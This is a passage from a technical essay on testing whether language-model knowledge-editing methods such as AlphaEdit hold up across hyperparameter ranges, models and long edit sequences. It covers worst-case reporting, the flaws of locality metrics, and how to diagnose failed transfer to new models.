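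The reduced plan supports only the weaker claim that less than 10% of the range fails. It runs each configuration in only one order, so it also needs a wider tolerance. It keeps all 500 edits per run because using fewer would widen every interval.

A single GPU can complete 16 runs in a day, and these are best used to try to refute the claim, since one confirmed failure inside the claimed range is enough to do so. The method's formulas can help identify settings that are likely to fail, such as a tight clamp combined with a high L2 coefficient. If all 16 runs pass at hand-picked settings, they give no confidence limit on how much of the range fails. Even with randomly chosen settings, 16 passes would show only that less than 17% of the range fails.

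## Reporting the worst case

Papers usually summarize the dozens of scores from a sweep with the mean or the best score. Neither shows the risk to someone who picks a configuration from the stated range without tuning it. Suppose 57 of 59 configurations score 90 and the other two score zero. The best score is 90 and the mean is 87, but about one in thirty of these users ends up with a ruined model.

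### What to print beside the mean

A paper can show the risk by also reporting the lowest score in the range, a low percentile, the share of configurations that collapse, and the full settings of the worst configuration. Other people can use those settings to reproduce the failure and avoid it.

The lowest score can only fall as the tester runs more configurations, so a more thorough sweep makes a method look worse. A percentile doesn't systematically fall as configurations are added. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which runs the same chatbot tasks many times, reports the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles alongside the mean. With 59 configurations, the 10th percentile is the sixth-lowest score. Five configurations could collapse without changing it, so a report also needs the lowest score and the share of configurations that collapse.

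A tester can compare sweeps of different sizes using Worst@k, a measure from *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025). In that benchmark, a model answers each of 60 cases ten times. Worst@k is the lowest of k scores drawn at random from the ten, averaged over the cases. For a sweep, Worst@29 is the average minimum over random sets of 29 configurations. If one of 59 configurations scores zero and the rest score 85, a set of 29 includes the bad one 49% of the time, so Worst@29 is about 43. The tester can compare that figure with the minimum of a rival's 29-run sweep.

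### Crashed and collapsed runs

A run that ends in infinite values has no score, so it is easily left out of the average. AlgoPerf, a benchmark that times how long an algorithm takes to train a network to a target, addresses this by giving an infinite score to any run that misses the target within its time limit (*Accelerating Neural Network Training*, 2025).

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, use a less strict rule. They train at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3, cap each run's final loss at that of an untrained model, and average how far the runs' losses lie above the best run's. Suppose six runs reach a loss of 3.0 and the seventh diverges. An untrained model that guesses evenly among their 32,101 tokens has a loss of 10.4, so the diverged run counts as 10.4. The average excess is then 7.4 / 7, or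 about 1.1, but it would be zero if the diverged run were dropped.

Editing scores already have a floor, so the simplest rule is to give a crashed run zero on everything. The tester should also count near misses separately from collapses. Both are failures, but a user would want to know whether to expect a score one point below the minimum or a destroyed model. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues made every AlgoPerf target 12% easier in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), and one algorithm rose from sixth place to first because it had narrowly missed several targets.

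### The lowest of many noisy scores

The lowest score in a sweep is usually below that configuration's true score, partly because of bad luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which a system keeps whichever rewrite of its own instructions scores best. If candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of four scores is too high by 1.03 standard errors on average, and the best of sixteen by 1.77. By symmetry, the lowest scores are too low by the same amounts. The lowest of 59 scores is too low by about 2.31 standard errors on average.

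If all 59 configurations have a true success rate of 90% and the tester scores each on its own 500 edits, the standard error is 1.3 points and the lowest score will be around 87%. With 50 edits each, it will be around 80%. If all configurations share the same 500 edits and any two have different outcomes on 15 of them, as in the earlier example, the part of the error specific to each configuration is about 0.55 points, and the downward bias in the lowest score shrinks to 1.3 points.

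When configurations truly differ, noise accounts for less of the gap between the lowest score and the mean. If true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.3, then 2² / (2² + 1.3²), or about 70%, of that gap is real. This formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which they don't when some configurations collapse. Sampling error can't plausibly turn a score of 90 into zero, so the correction matters for mildly low scores rather than for collapses.

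The remedy is to rerun the worst few configurations on fresh edits and report the new scores. The bias this corrects can be large when the original test is small. In Hu and Tang's loops, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy when 16 test items were reused, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256 items. Scoring both the first and the final instruction on 64 fresh items removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A tester should likewise run both the default and the worst configurations on the same fresh edits, and use several hundred of them.

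Rerunning only the lowest-scoring configuration introduces an error in the other direction. Patterson and colleagues point out that researchers who pick the best configuration from noisy scores and retest it may have picked the wrong one, so the retest tends to underestimate the true best score. Similarly, retesting only the apparent worst configuration tends to overestimate the true worst score. Retesting the lowest five makes it more likely that the true worst configuration is among them.

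Bias also depends on which scores the tester takes the minimum of. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that with ten or fewer random seeds, picking the best setting separately for each environment gave a bias several times larger than picking one setting for all environments. A separate minimum for each model therefore probably needs more checking than the minimum of an average over models.

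Fresh edits can also show whether a collapse came from the configuration or from one unlucky edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting edits, reproduces a known case in which a single ROME edit ruins a model. The edit's subject was one token long and came first in the prompt, and the size of the weight update was three orders of magnitude outside its normal range. If a collapse disappears on fresh edits, evaluators should report this but still count the collapse, because users may submit such an edit.

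### Searching for failures, and the absurd range

Random draws estimate how common failures are, but an optimizer can search for the worst one directly. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) uses half its budget to search for the highest-scoring prompt format and half to search for the lowest, testing each format in proportion to its chance of being the extreme one. *QuickScope* (2026) reports that a similar adaptive search found more reliably difficult benchmark questions than uniform sampling, with fewer false alarms from noise. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits a statistical model to the runs so far, then picks new runs where the model's predictions are uncertain or indicate failure.

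None of these studies concerns knowledge editing, where the savings would probably be smaller. A prompt format can be tested quickly on a handful of questions, whereas most of the time in a sequential editing run goes to making the edits. An optimizer also needs a score that changes with the settings, so the average probability of the new answer is a better target than edit success, which often stays the same. The estimate of how much of the range fails can't include the runs the optimizer chooses. It makes sense to finish the random draws first and then start the optimizer from the few settings that scored lowest.

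A tester can make any method fail by choosing an absurd range, such as one that includes a learning rate of 1,000. This is one more reason to fix and justify the ranges before the first run. Failures outside those ranges then show how much margin the method has, but they don't refute the claim that it is robust.

The choice of search range can decide a result even when nobody intends to mislead. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known comparison of optimizers on an image classifier. Adam did worse than plain gradient descent when they tuned only the learning rate, but equally well when they also tuned a small constant in Adam's formula. To model the danger, the paper imagines a demon who may choose any search ranges and random seeds and erase any records, and asks which conclusions would survive. *Between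 Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) develops the same argument and advises researchers to state how they chose their ranges. It adds that what counts as a reasonable choice depends on what the field accepts.

Combinations are harder to judge than single values. A norm clamp of 4 and a weight decay of 0.5 both appear in published AlphaEdit configurations, but for different models. An author might call the pair absurd, but a user who copies settings from two papers could easily end up with it. An author who wants to exclude it has to state the exclusion in the claim in advance.

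### Judging several scores at once

The worst configuration for one score can be among the best for another. An edit too weak to change anything leaves unrelated answers intact, and one strong enough to severely damage the model may still produce the new answer. In Yang and colleagues' *Mirage* study, GRACE had a locality of 1.000 on three models after 1,000 sequential edits, but its edit success was about 0.02 when the models answered freely. Under the usual scoring, fine-tuning on Llama-3-8b had an edit success of 0.925 but a locality of 0.127.

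Measuring both edit success and locality can still miss a collapse. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 sequential edits with five pairings of model and method. Three fell to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, including AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, which dropped from 62.75% to 27.5%. Edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked normal. Anand used the settings shipped with the code, except for a smaller covariance sample, which may have contributed to the collapse for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. *Moir* (2026) explains that locality tests draw their prompts from the same kind of data as the edits, so they can't detect damage elsewhere.

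General-ability scores can also miss damage from editing. With a cautiously tuned LoRA, Anand's Qwen model had exactly the same MMLU score before and after editing, but its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% on questions about unedited facts where retrieved documents disagreed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found that models edited by nine methods also gave the new answer when the prompt was negated. No set of scores covers every kind of damage, so a claim of robustness applies only to the scores it names.

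The three common ways to combine scores can lead to different conclusions. For example, one configuration might score 75 on each of edit success, generalization and locality, while another scores 100, 100 and 50.

- The harmonic mean is 75 for both. It falls to zero if any score does, so it catches collapse, but high scores can make up for a moderate loss.
- The minimum across scores is 75 for the first and 50 for the second. It treats a point of locality as equal to a point of edit success, and it ignores every score except the lowest.
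- Separate minimum scores let the user decide. If each has to reach 70, the first configuration passes and the second fails. If edit success has to reach 90 and locality only 40, the verdict reverses.

The minimum across scores and the harmonic mean can both hide a change in a single score, as the sweep of MO-IKE in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* shows. With its default settings, MO-IKE scores 92.0 on reliability, 79.0 on generalization and 57.7 on specificity, with a harmonic mean of 73.4. Raising one penalty weight a hundredfold gives 90.0, 80.0 and 57.7, and raising the other gives 91.7, 76.7 and 57.7. Across the three settings, the minimum stays at 57.7 and the harmonic mean varies by 0.7 points, while generalization varies by 3.3.

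A verdict is therefore best based on separate minimum scores for edit success and locality. The tester has to check each configuration against both minimums, because the lowest edit success and the lowest locality often come from different configurations. If four configurations fail on edit success and five fail on locality, the total number that fail is between five and nine, depending on how many fail on both.

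### Locality scores that barely respond

All of this depends on scores that change when the model does. As described earlier, *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* found that the usual locality scores barely changed on Llama-3-8B when MEMIT's penalty weight did. Liu and colleagues ran the same test on GPT2-XL and Qwen2.5-7B, with five weights from 1.5 million down to 150. The next table compares the usual scores with top-1 agreement, which is how often the edited and unedited models rank the same token first.

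The usual score is the neighbourhood score for CounterFact and token accuracy for ZsRE. Arrows run from the strongest penalty to the weakest.

| Model and data | Unedited, usual score | Usual score | Top-1 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 89.3 | 89.7 → 87.1 | 95.4 → 74.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 38.5 | 39.4 → 42.9 | 82.6 → 29.4 |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 77.8 | 77.8 → 68.4 | 95.6 → 57.9 |
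| GPT2-XL, ZsRE | 24.9 | 25.3 → 23.8 | 99.4 → 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 85.8 | 85.5 → 68.5 | 92.4 → 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 38.6 | 41.1 → 23.9 | 49.5 → 4.5 |

On Llama-3-8B with CounterFact, the whole ten-thousandfold range would pass a five-point tolerance under the usual neighbourhood score but fail it by a wide margin under top-1 agreement. The neighbourhood score is still of some use, since it changes by 9 and 17 points on the other two models. Token accuracy on ZsRE is less trustworthy. On Qwen2.5-7B at a penalty of 150,000, it was 46.5, well above the unedited model's 38.6, even though top-1 agreement had fallen to 17.0.

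One reason is that the reference answers often aren't the model's own. When a language model graded the answers, unedited Llama-3-8B agreed with the reference on only 33% of 2,000 ZsRE locality questions. On the rest, token accuracy was still 37.6%, because the test supplies the earlier tokens of the reference answer and the later ones are often easy to guess. For example, "Institute of Technology" is likely to follow "Massachusetts" whatever the question.

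The usual scores also rank methods inconsistently between the two data sets. Across ten editing methods, the rank correlation was −0.09 for the usual scores and 0.97 for top-1 agreement.

Top-1 agreement compares only the first token after the prompt, so it counts harmless rewording as disagreement and misses damage later in an answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that penalty strength is also an imperfect proxy for damage. Reporting agreement beside the usual score takes little extra work, since both use the same prompts.

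### Edit success when the test supplies the answer

Edit success has a related problem, which the *Mirage* study examined most closely. Yang and colleagues built a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering data sets and edited models to correct their wrong answers. They then made single edits to Llama-3-8b for 3,000 of these questions and scored the results in several ways. Every prompt in this table includes task instructions, and each column changes one part of the scoring from the column before it.

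| Method | Correct tokens supplied | Model's own tokens | Judge replaces token matching | Model stops by itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 0.937 | 0.800 | 0.751 | 0.528 |
| ROME | 0.930 | 0.851 | 0.783 | 0.556 |
| MEMIT | 0.907 | 0.786 | 0.704 | 0.529 |
| GRACE | 0.412 | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| WISE | 0.838 | 0.592 | 0.482 | 0.108 |

ROME leads WISE by 9 points in the first column and by 45 in the last. Supplying the correct tokens explains part of the change in this gap. Cutting the output at the length of the correct answer can have a larger effect, because it removes anything the model writes after that point. With bare questions, fine-tuning scored 1.000 whether or not the test supplied the tokens, but 0.202 when the output ran until the model stopped generating.

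Yang and colleagues compared different methods, not configurations of one method, so applying their result to sweeps is an inference, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose answers are three tokens long and a change of setting lowers the chance of getting each token right, given the correct ones before it, from 95% to 80%. Token accuracy falls by 15 points, while the chance of freely generating a fully correct answer falls from 86% (0.95³) to 51% (0.80³).

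Evaluation practice has begun to include free generation, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats it as a core metric. A tester short of time can screen configurations with the faster score, then run free generation on the default and the weakest ones.

### A specimen report

Every number in the next two tables is invented. They represent a hypothetical test of 59 random configurations of AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B, each run on 500 sequential edits in three orders. Edit success and generalization are scored on freely generated answers, and locality is measured by top-1 agreement. One configuration crashed and is scored as zero.

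| | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum fixed in advance | 80 | 65 | 70 | 56 |
| Default | 93.4 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 60.2 |
| Best | 96.2 | 83.5 | 90.3 | 61.0 |
| Mean | 88.3 | 73.5 | 77.3 | 58.2 |
| 10th percentile | 84.0 | 67.9 | 72.3 | 57.6 |
| Lowest | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lowest without a collapse | 77.8 | 61.5 | 58.2 | 54.1 |
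| Configurations below the minimum | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Two configurations crashed or collapsed, and five missed at least one minimum. A claim that every configuration passes is therefore false, even though all four means and all four 10th percentiles pass.

The second table lists those five configurations, with arrows from the first score to the score on fresh edits. A real report would give every setting. Configuration 52 recovers, but it still counts as one of the five failures. Removing failures that recover, without also retesting the configurations that passed, would keep any lucky passes and bias the result in the method's favor.

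| Configuration | L2 | Norm clamp | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 | 1.1 | 3.9 | Crashed → crashed | Crashed → crashed | Crashed → crashed | Crashed → crashed |
| 17 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.0 → 4.1 | 2.2 → 2.9 | 1.4 → 1.9 | 25.1 → 24.8 |
| 33 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 94.8 → 94.1 | 81.7 → 81.0 | 58.2 → 59.5 | 54.1 → 54.6 |
| 52 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 95.3 → 94.9 | 82.4 → 81.6 | 67.9 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 57.4 |
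| 8 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 77.8 → 79.2 | 61.5 → 62.9 | 89.6 → 89.1 | 60.9 → 60.7 |

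## Checking other models, longer edit sequences and other data

A sweep with 500 edits on one model can't show how the method will perform on a different model or after 10,000 edits. The tester has to run the chosen configuration unchanged in the new case, then retune the method there to see how much the results improve.

### Freezing and retuning

The check has four steps:

1. Fix the configuration, along with a rule for any value that the tester can't copy directly, such as the numbers of the edited layers.
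2. Run it on models that played no part in the tuning, with several edit orders.
3. Retune the settings on each new model, using edits reserved for tuning. With 29 random configurations, there is a 95% chance that at least one comes from the best tenth of the range. The frozen configuration should be among the candidates too.
4. Score the frozen and retuned configurations on fresh edits, and report both scores along with the transfer loss.

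The retuning takes about 44 GPU-hours for a model the size of Llama3-8B, based on the earlier estimate of 1.5 hours per run. Readers need both scores because a method that fails with every configuration also has a transfer loss of zero.

A tester can check a rule for carrying settings over to a new model by trying it on models whose good settings are already known. Suresh and Hariharan, who applied AlphaEdit to five new models, edited layers at roughly 15% to 30% of each model's depth. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, that range ends at about layer 14, so the rule would miss most of AlphaEdit's published default of layers 13–17, even though that default works.

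The new models should differ in family, size and layer design, ideally with some pairs that differ in only one of these. Ren and colleagues tested AlphaEdit in sequential editing and got an edit success of zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat but 28.05% on Llama-2-13B. The two models share a layer design, so the design alone can't explain the smaller one's collapse.

Further training also affects how well edits work. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the same layers as Llama-3.1-8B but writes out its reasoning before it answers. AlphaEdit's sequential edit success was 46% on this model and 69% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ren and colleagues read the outputs of edited reasoning models and found cases where the reasoning started from the new answer and then abandoned it. In one case, the edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, but the model's reasoning began with "Dagobert?" and ended with Clovis I.

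### What the AlphaEdit reproduction found

Suresh and Hariharan first reran the official code with its released settings on the three models in the original paper's main results, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. CounterFact efficacy was 99.25 on Llama3-8B, 99.50 on GPT2-XL and 99.80 on GPT-J, all within 0.4 points of the figures Fang and colleagues published. On ZsRE, the largest difference in edit success was on GPT2-XL, with 93.05 against 94.81. No settings were intentionally changed, so this gap of almost two points shows roughly how much noise a tolerance has to exceed.

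They then wrote new configurations for five models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters, using the depth rule to choose the layers. The table shows scores before and after 2,000 edits.

| Model | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact neighbourhood score | ZsRE edit success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.2-1B | 15.25 → 91.70 | 85.12 → 59.97 | 29.85 → 88.04 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.20 → 97.45 | 87.14 → 66.46 | 32.66 → 92.88 |
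| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.65 → 99.80 | 84.01 → 79.97 | 40.93 → 96.81 |
| Gemma2-2B | 12.80 → 45.25 | 86.08 → 55.24 | 10.85 → 0.43 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 46.35 → 48.85 | 54.46 → 49.70 | 2.15 → 0.00 |

AlphaEdit worked on three of the five models without reported tuning, which is decent evidence that its settings transfer to some extent. On the other two, Gemma2-2B and Phi3-3.8B, CounterFact efficacy was near chance and ZsRE edit success was lower than before editing. The study reports no full retuning on either model, so AlphaEdit's transfer loss on them is unknown.

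An editing method that works on one model may fail on another from the same family. AlphaEdit scored 99.80 on Qwen2.5-3B here but zero on Qwen2.5-7B in experiments by Jeong and colleagues. The scoring rule, settings and number of edits also differed, so model size may not be the reason.

One of the three successful models was severely damaged despite its high edit success. Llama3.2-3B's F1 score on MMLU fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000, when its CounterFact efficacy was still 97.45. It came close to the abrupt drop to near zero that Suresh and Hariharan write no model had.

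Many of the model's other scores settled at 0.33, which is the class-averaged F1 of a model that always gives the same answer on a test with two equally common answers. The constant 0.33 on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses the right requests, therefore looks more like collapse than the stability the paper describes.

### Bad setting, incompatible architecture or broken evaluation

When a frozen configuration fails on a new model, the settings may be wrong for that model, the method may not suit its architecture, or the scoring code may be faulty, and each of these causes has a separate test.

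| Cause | Test | Result that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken evaluation | Score the unedited model on facts it knows, then state each new fact in the prompt and score again | Known facts score near chance, or stated facts score low |
| Bad setting | Retune, including the layers | Another configuration succeeds |
| Incompatible architecture | Change only the suspect feature, or adapt the method to it, with the settings fixed | Edit success returns |

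The evaluation test should come first, because the other two depend on its scores.

Phi3-3.8B fails that test. Its CounterFact efficacy was 46.35 before any edits, whereas the other unedited models scored between 8 and 22. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the unedited model gave Paris a probability of 0.00014 and Berlin 0.00017, although it wrote fluent and accurate text when generating freely. Comparing probabilities that don't separate Paris from Berlin can't show whether an edit worked, so the score of 48.85 after editing is not evidence for or against AlphaEdit.

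Suresh and Hariharan looked for a stray start-of-text token and found none, but the tokens they list suggest another possible error. The tokenizer splits the answer "Paris" into tokens 29871 and 3681. In the Llama 2 vocabulary, which Phi3-3.8B shares, 29871 is a bare space and 3681 is "Paris" with a space already attached. If the scoring code expects both, it includes an extra space that the model has little reason to produce, and every answer gets a tiny probability. Removing token 29871 and scoring the unedited model again would test this in minutes.

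The paper proposes a different cause, Phi-3's fused projections. Phi-3 stores the attention block's query, key and value matrices as one matrix, and two of the MLP's matrices as another. But multiplying by stacked matrices gives the same numbers as multiplying by each separately, so fusing them can't change the keys that AlphaEdit uses. The matrix that AlphaEdit edits isn't fused, and the researchers confirmed that the code could find it. To rule out fusion completely, a tester could split the fused matrices, check that the model's outputs stay the same and repeat the edits.

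**Gemma2-2B** had a broken evaluation at first, because of the start-of-text token described earlier. With that corrected, the unedited model gave Paris a probability of 0.20 and Berlin 0.00014, so the scoring could tell them apart. Editing still failed. The paper attributes this to a normalization step that Gemma 2 applies to the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state. Without its learned scaling factors, the step rescales an output m with d entries to a fixed length:

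N(m) = √d · m / ‖m‖

AlphaEdit assumes that changing the MLP's output by r shifts the hidden state by r. In Gemma 2, the shift is N(m + r) − N(m), where m is the MLP's original output and N is the normalization applied to it. Lengthening m without changing its direction therefore has no effect. A small change at right angles to m is multiplied by √d / ‖m‖, so the shift is smaller than intended if ‖m‖ is greater than √d and larger if ‖m‖ is less than √d. No change can shift the hidden state by more than 2√d.

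This could well explain why edits fail. The paper also suggests that normalization undermines AlphaEdit's protection of old facts, but that doesn't follow, because if an update leaves m unchanged for an old key, N(m) is unchanged too. Normalization can only rescale the small changes that the null-space threshold allows.

Suresh and Hariharan present these architectural causes as possibilities and did not test either by intervention. Retuning alone might not show whether normalization is the cause in Gemma. The factor √d / ‖m‖ acts like a badly chosen edit strength, so a different norm clamp or L2 coefficient could restore some edit success even if normalization is the cause. A cleaner test would keep every setting fixed and solve for an MLP output whose normalized version gives the intended shift. Another would run the same pipeline on the first generation of Gemma, which lacks this normalization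 step and which Fang and colleagues included among their additional models.

On any model, testing an edit before the weight update can narrow down why it failed. Once the search has found the target shift δ, the tester can add it directly to the hidden state. If the model still doesn't give the new object, the problem is in the search or the scoring. If it does, but the edit fails after the weights are updated, the problem is in that second stage, where Gemma's normalization would interfere.

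Text generation results show why the unedited model is a useful control. CounterFact's consistency score compares text the model generates with a reference text. After editing, Llama3-8B scored 3.44 in the reproduction and 32.40 in the original paper. The unedited model also scored much lower in the reproduction (3.55, compared with 24.14), so editing can't account for the whole gap.

Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the official code's generation function is at fault. It starts generating for the whole batch at the length of the shortest prompt, which may misalign the stored context of longer prompts. When they switched to a standard function and ran prompts individually, the unedited models' scores moved closer to the published ones, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. Either another fault remains, or editing damaged free generation in a way that did not show up in the probability-based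 scores.

### Longer edit sequences

The reproduction also applied up to 10,000 sequential edits to four models. The table shows CounterFact efficacy at three points, with the number of entries in each model's keys.

| Model | Key entries | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 6,400 | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 8,192 | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
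| Llama3-8B | 14,336 | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

All four models were near chance after 5,000 edits, but GPT-J was almost back to its earlier level after 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this is a real recovery or an evaluation artifact, but an artifact seems more likely.

The published standard errors match samples of 5,000 and 10,000 edits, so the last column appears to cover every edit. Even if all of the last 5,000 edits to GPT-J succeeded, at least 95.7% of the first 5,000 must have succeeded too. Nearly half of those first 5,000 edits would have had to go from failing to succeeding while the code was editing other facts.

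AlphaEdit's objective makes such a recovery harder, because one of its terms penalizes changes to the layer's outputs for previously edited keys. The term is meant to preserve correct outputs, but after a collapse it would also penalize later updates that repair wrong ones.

The general ability scores also don't fit a collapse at 5,000 edits. Llama3-8B still had an F1 score of 0.52 on MMLU, down from 0.61 before editing, and 0.86 on a sentiment test, down from 0.98. GPT-J scored 0.77 on the sentiment test, slightly above its original 0.75. Models whose output no longer depended on the prompt couldn't have scored this high. By 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B had fallen to 0.11 on MMLU and 0.38 on sentiment, even though its CounterFact efficacy had risen by 20 points. Either a scoring fault at 5,000 edits or CounterFact scores from a different run would explain the mismatch.

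To check whether the recovery is real, a tester could save the weights after 5,000 edits, reload them in a fresh process and score both CounterFact and general ability. If CounterFact efficacy is still near 48%, the tester should continue editing from those weights. If the recovery is real, old facts would then return, and repeating the test with another edit order would show whether the result was due to chance.

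Even without a collapse at 5,000, a default tuned at 2,000 edits need not suit 10,000, because three things change as edits accumulate.

The layer runs out of capacity because it can return independent values for at most as many keys as a key has entries, and AlphaEdit's projection lowers that limit by removing some of the directions a key can take. With 10,000 edits, the edits outnumber the key entries in GPT2-XL and Llama3.2-3B, the two models that ended near chance. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but comparing the number of edits with the number of directions AlphaEdit keeps is an easy precaution.

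The balance within the update formula shifts too. The term for earlier edits, KₚKₚᵀP, grows with every batch, while the L2 coefficient stays fixed. Suppose that ‖Pk‖² is 10 for every key and that the old keys spread evenly over 10,000 free directions. After n edits, a new edit achieves about this share of its intended change:

share = 10 / (10 + L2 + n/1,000)

With an L2 of 1, the share falls from 91% at the start to 77% after 2,000 edits and 48% after 10,000. With an L2 of 10, it falls from 50% to 45% and then 33% at the same points. As edits accumulate, new edits become weaker under either value, and the choice between the two matters less for writing them.

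Small disturbances to old facts also add up. With a null-space threshold τ, the total disturbance is at most τ‖Δ‖², where Δ is the total update. If individual updates are similar in size and point in unrelated directions, ‖Δ‖² grows in proportion to their number, so this upper bound is five times as large after 10,000 edits as after 2,000. A threshold that protects old facts well enough over 2,000 edits may be too loose for 10,000.

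Testers should score the model at several points in the edit sequence, such as after 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 edits, and retune the settings at the largest number of edits their claim will cover. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, AlphaEdit's edit success on Llama-3.1 was 83% after one edit and 84% after 200, but 74% after 1,000, so a test that stopped at 200 edits would have missed the decline.

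At each point, it helps to score the oldest 500 edits separately from the newest 500. If only the oldest ones fail, the model is losing earlier edits. If the newest ones fail as well, new edits are no longer working.

### Why two Llama 3 scores differ by 25 points

The reproduction reports an edit success of 94.45 for AlphaEdit on ZsRE, while Ren and colleagues report 69.49. These scores come from different protocols.

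| | Reproduction | Ren et al. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Code | Official AlphaEdit code | EasyEdit |
| Edits | 2,000, in batches of 100 | About 1,300, one at a time |
| Scoring | Model's probabilities for the answer | Free generation, judged by another language model |
| Unedited score | 37.02 | 2.70 |
| Edited score | 94.45 | 69.49 |

The unedited scores already differ by 34 points, probably mainly because supplying an answer's earlier tokens raises token accuracy.

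Ren and colleagues measured 83% after a single edit, so about 11 points of the 25-point gap in the edited scores were already there before edits could accumulate. Those points must come from the scoring, the model, the code or its settings. The other 14 or so points appeared as the sequence grew. Editing one fact at a time may have contributed, since AlphaEdit did much better with larger batches in the GEDIT experiments.

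Scoring one saved model under both rules would isolate the effect of the scoring rule without making any new edits. The tester could then change the batch size, the code and the model one at a time.

After matching the published ZsRE scores, Suresh and Hariharan remark that AlphaEdit's improvements "do not seem to be sensitive to minor implementation or experimental variations". They ran only the released configuration, so their results support the claim that other people can reproduce the scores, but not a claim about other settings. Changing the L2 coefficient had large effects in the experiment by Ren and colleagues.

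### Moving to other data

The same four steps apply to new data on the same model. The evaluation test matters even more here because converting the data into edits can remove information.

Ren and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on ELKEN, a data set of events that each change several facts. They had GPT-4o break each event into separate subject–relation–object facts, then applied these as edits one after another. On Llama-3.1, accuracy on questions about the events rose only from 7.08% to 14.22%, and locality fell from 56.73% to 19.96%. The retrieval editor SCR received the original event text instead and answered 53.04% of the questions correctly.

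Some of AlphaEdit's low score may come from the conversion. In one worked example in GPT-4o's instructions, a man founds a company in Bergen and appoints a chief executive. The example turns this event into two facts, one about the founder and one about the chief executive, and leaves out Bergen. If GPT-4o followed that example, no configuration could teach the edited model where the company was founded.

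A tester can measure this loss by asking the unedited model the same questions twice, once with the extracted facts in the prompt and once with the original event text. If accuracy is much lower with the extracted facts, the tester should fix the conversion before retuning any settings.

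## Giving the compared methods the same tuning

To test a claim that one method is less sensitive than another, a tester has to sweep both methods and compare how much their scores vary. Running the rival method at a single configuration doesn't show how much its score varies. *MetaKE* allows a comparison because its sweep of the KL weight also covered AlphaEdit.

Unequal tuning can also put methods in the wrong order. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each has a mean score of 80 and a standard deviation of 4 across reasonable configurations. A researcher who tries nine configurations of the first method but only one of the second, and reports the best score for each, will on average report about 86 for the first and 80 for the second. A published default is usually better than a random configuration, so the gap tends to be smaller in practice, unless the default comes from tuning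 on another model or a shorter edit sequence.

### How training order made fine-tuning look weak

For years, editing papers used fine-tuning as a baseline, and every other method beat it. In a 2026 talk, Yang and colleagues summarize their objection as "Wrong pipeline, wrong conclusion" and cite the papers on AlphaEdit and RLEdit (a trained editor) as examples.

Yang and colleagues examined the code behind such baselines. The code trained the model on one edit until the model had memorized it, then moved to the next and never went back. They call this order depth-first. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first and passes over the whole data set several times. They ran four fine-tuning methods in both orders, with a batch size of 1 and the other settings constant. The table shows scores for LLaMA3-8B on ZsRE, with arrows from depth-first to breadth-first.

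| Method | Edit success | Generalization | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.8 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 69.7 | 44.8 → 49.9 |
| RoseLoRA | 0.3 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.7 | 57.1 → 57.4 |
| FT-L | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 15.0 → 23.5 |

FT-M leads AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, by 71.5 points on edit success with depth-first training, but by only 9.2 points with breadth-first training. Most of the original gap therefore arose because depth-first training lowered AdaLoRA's score more than FT-M's.

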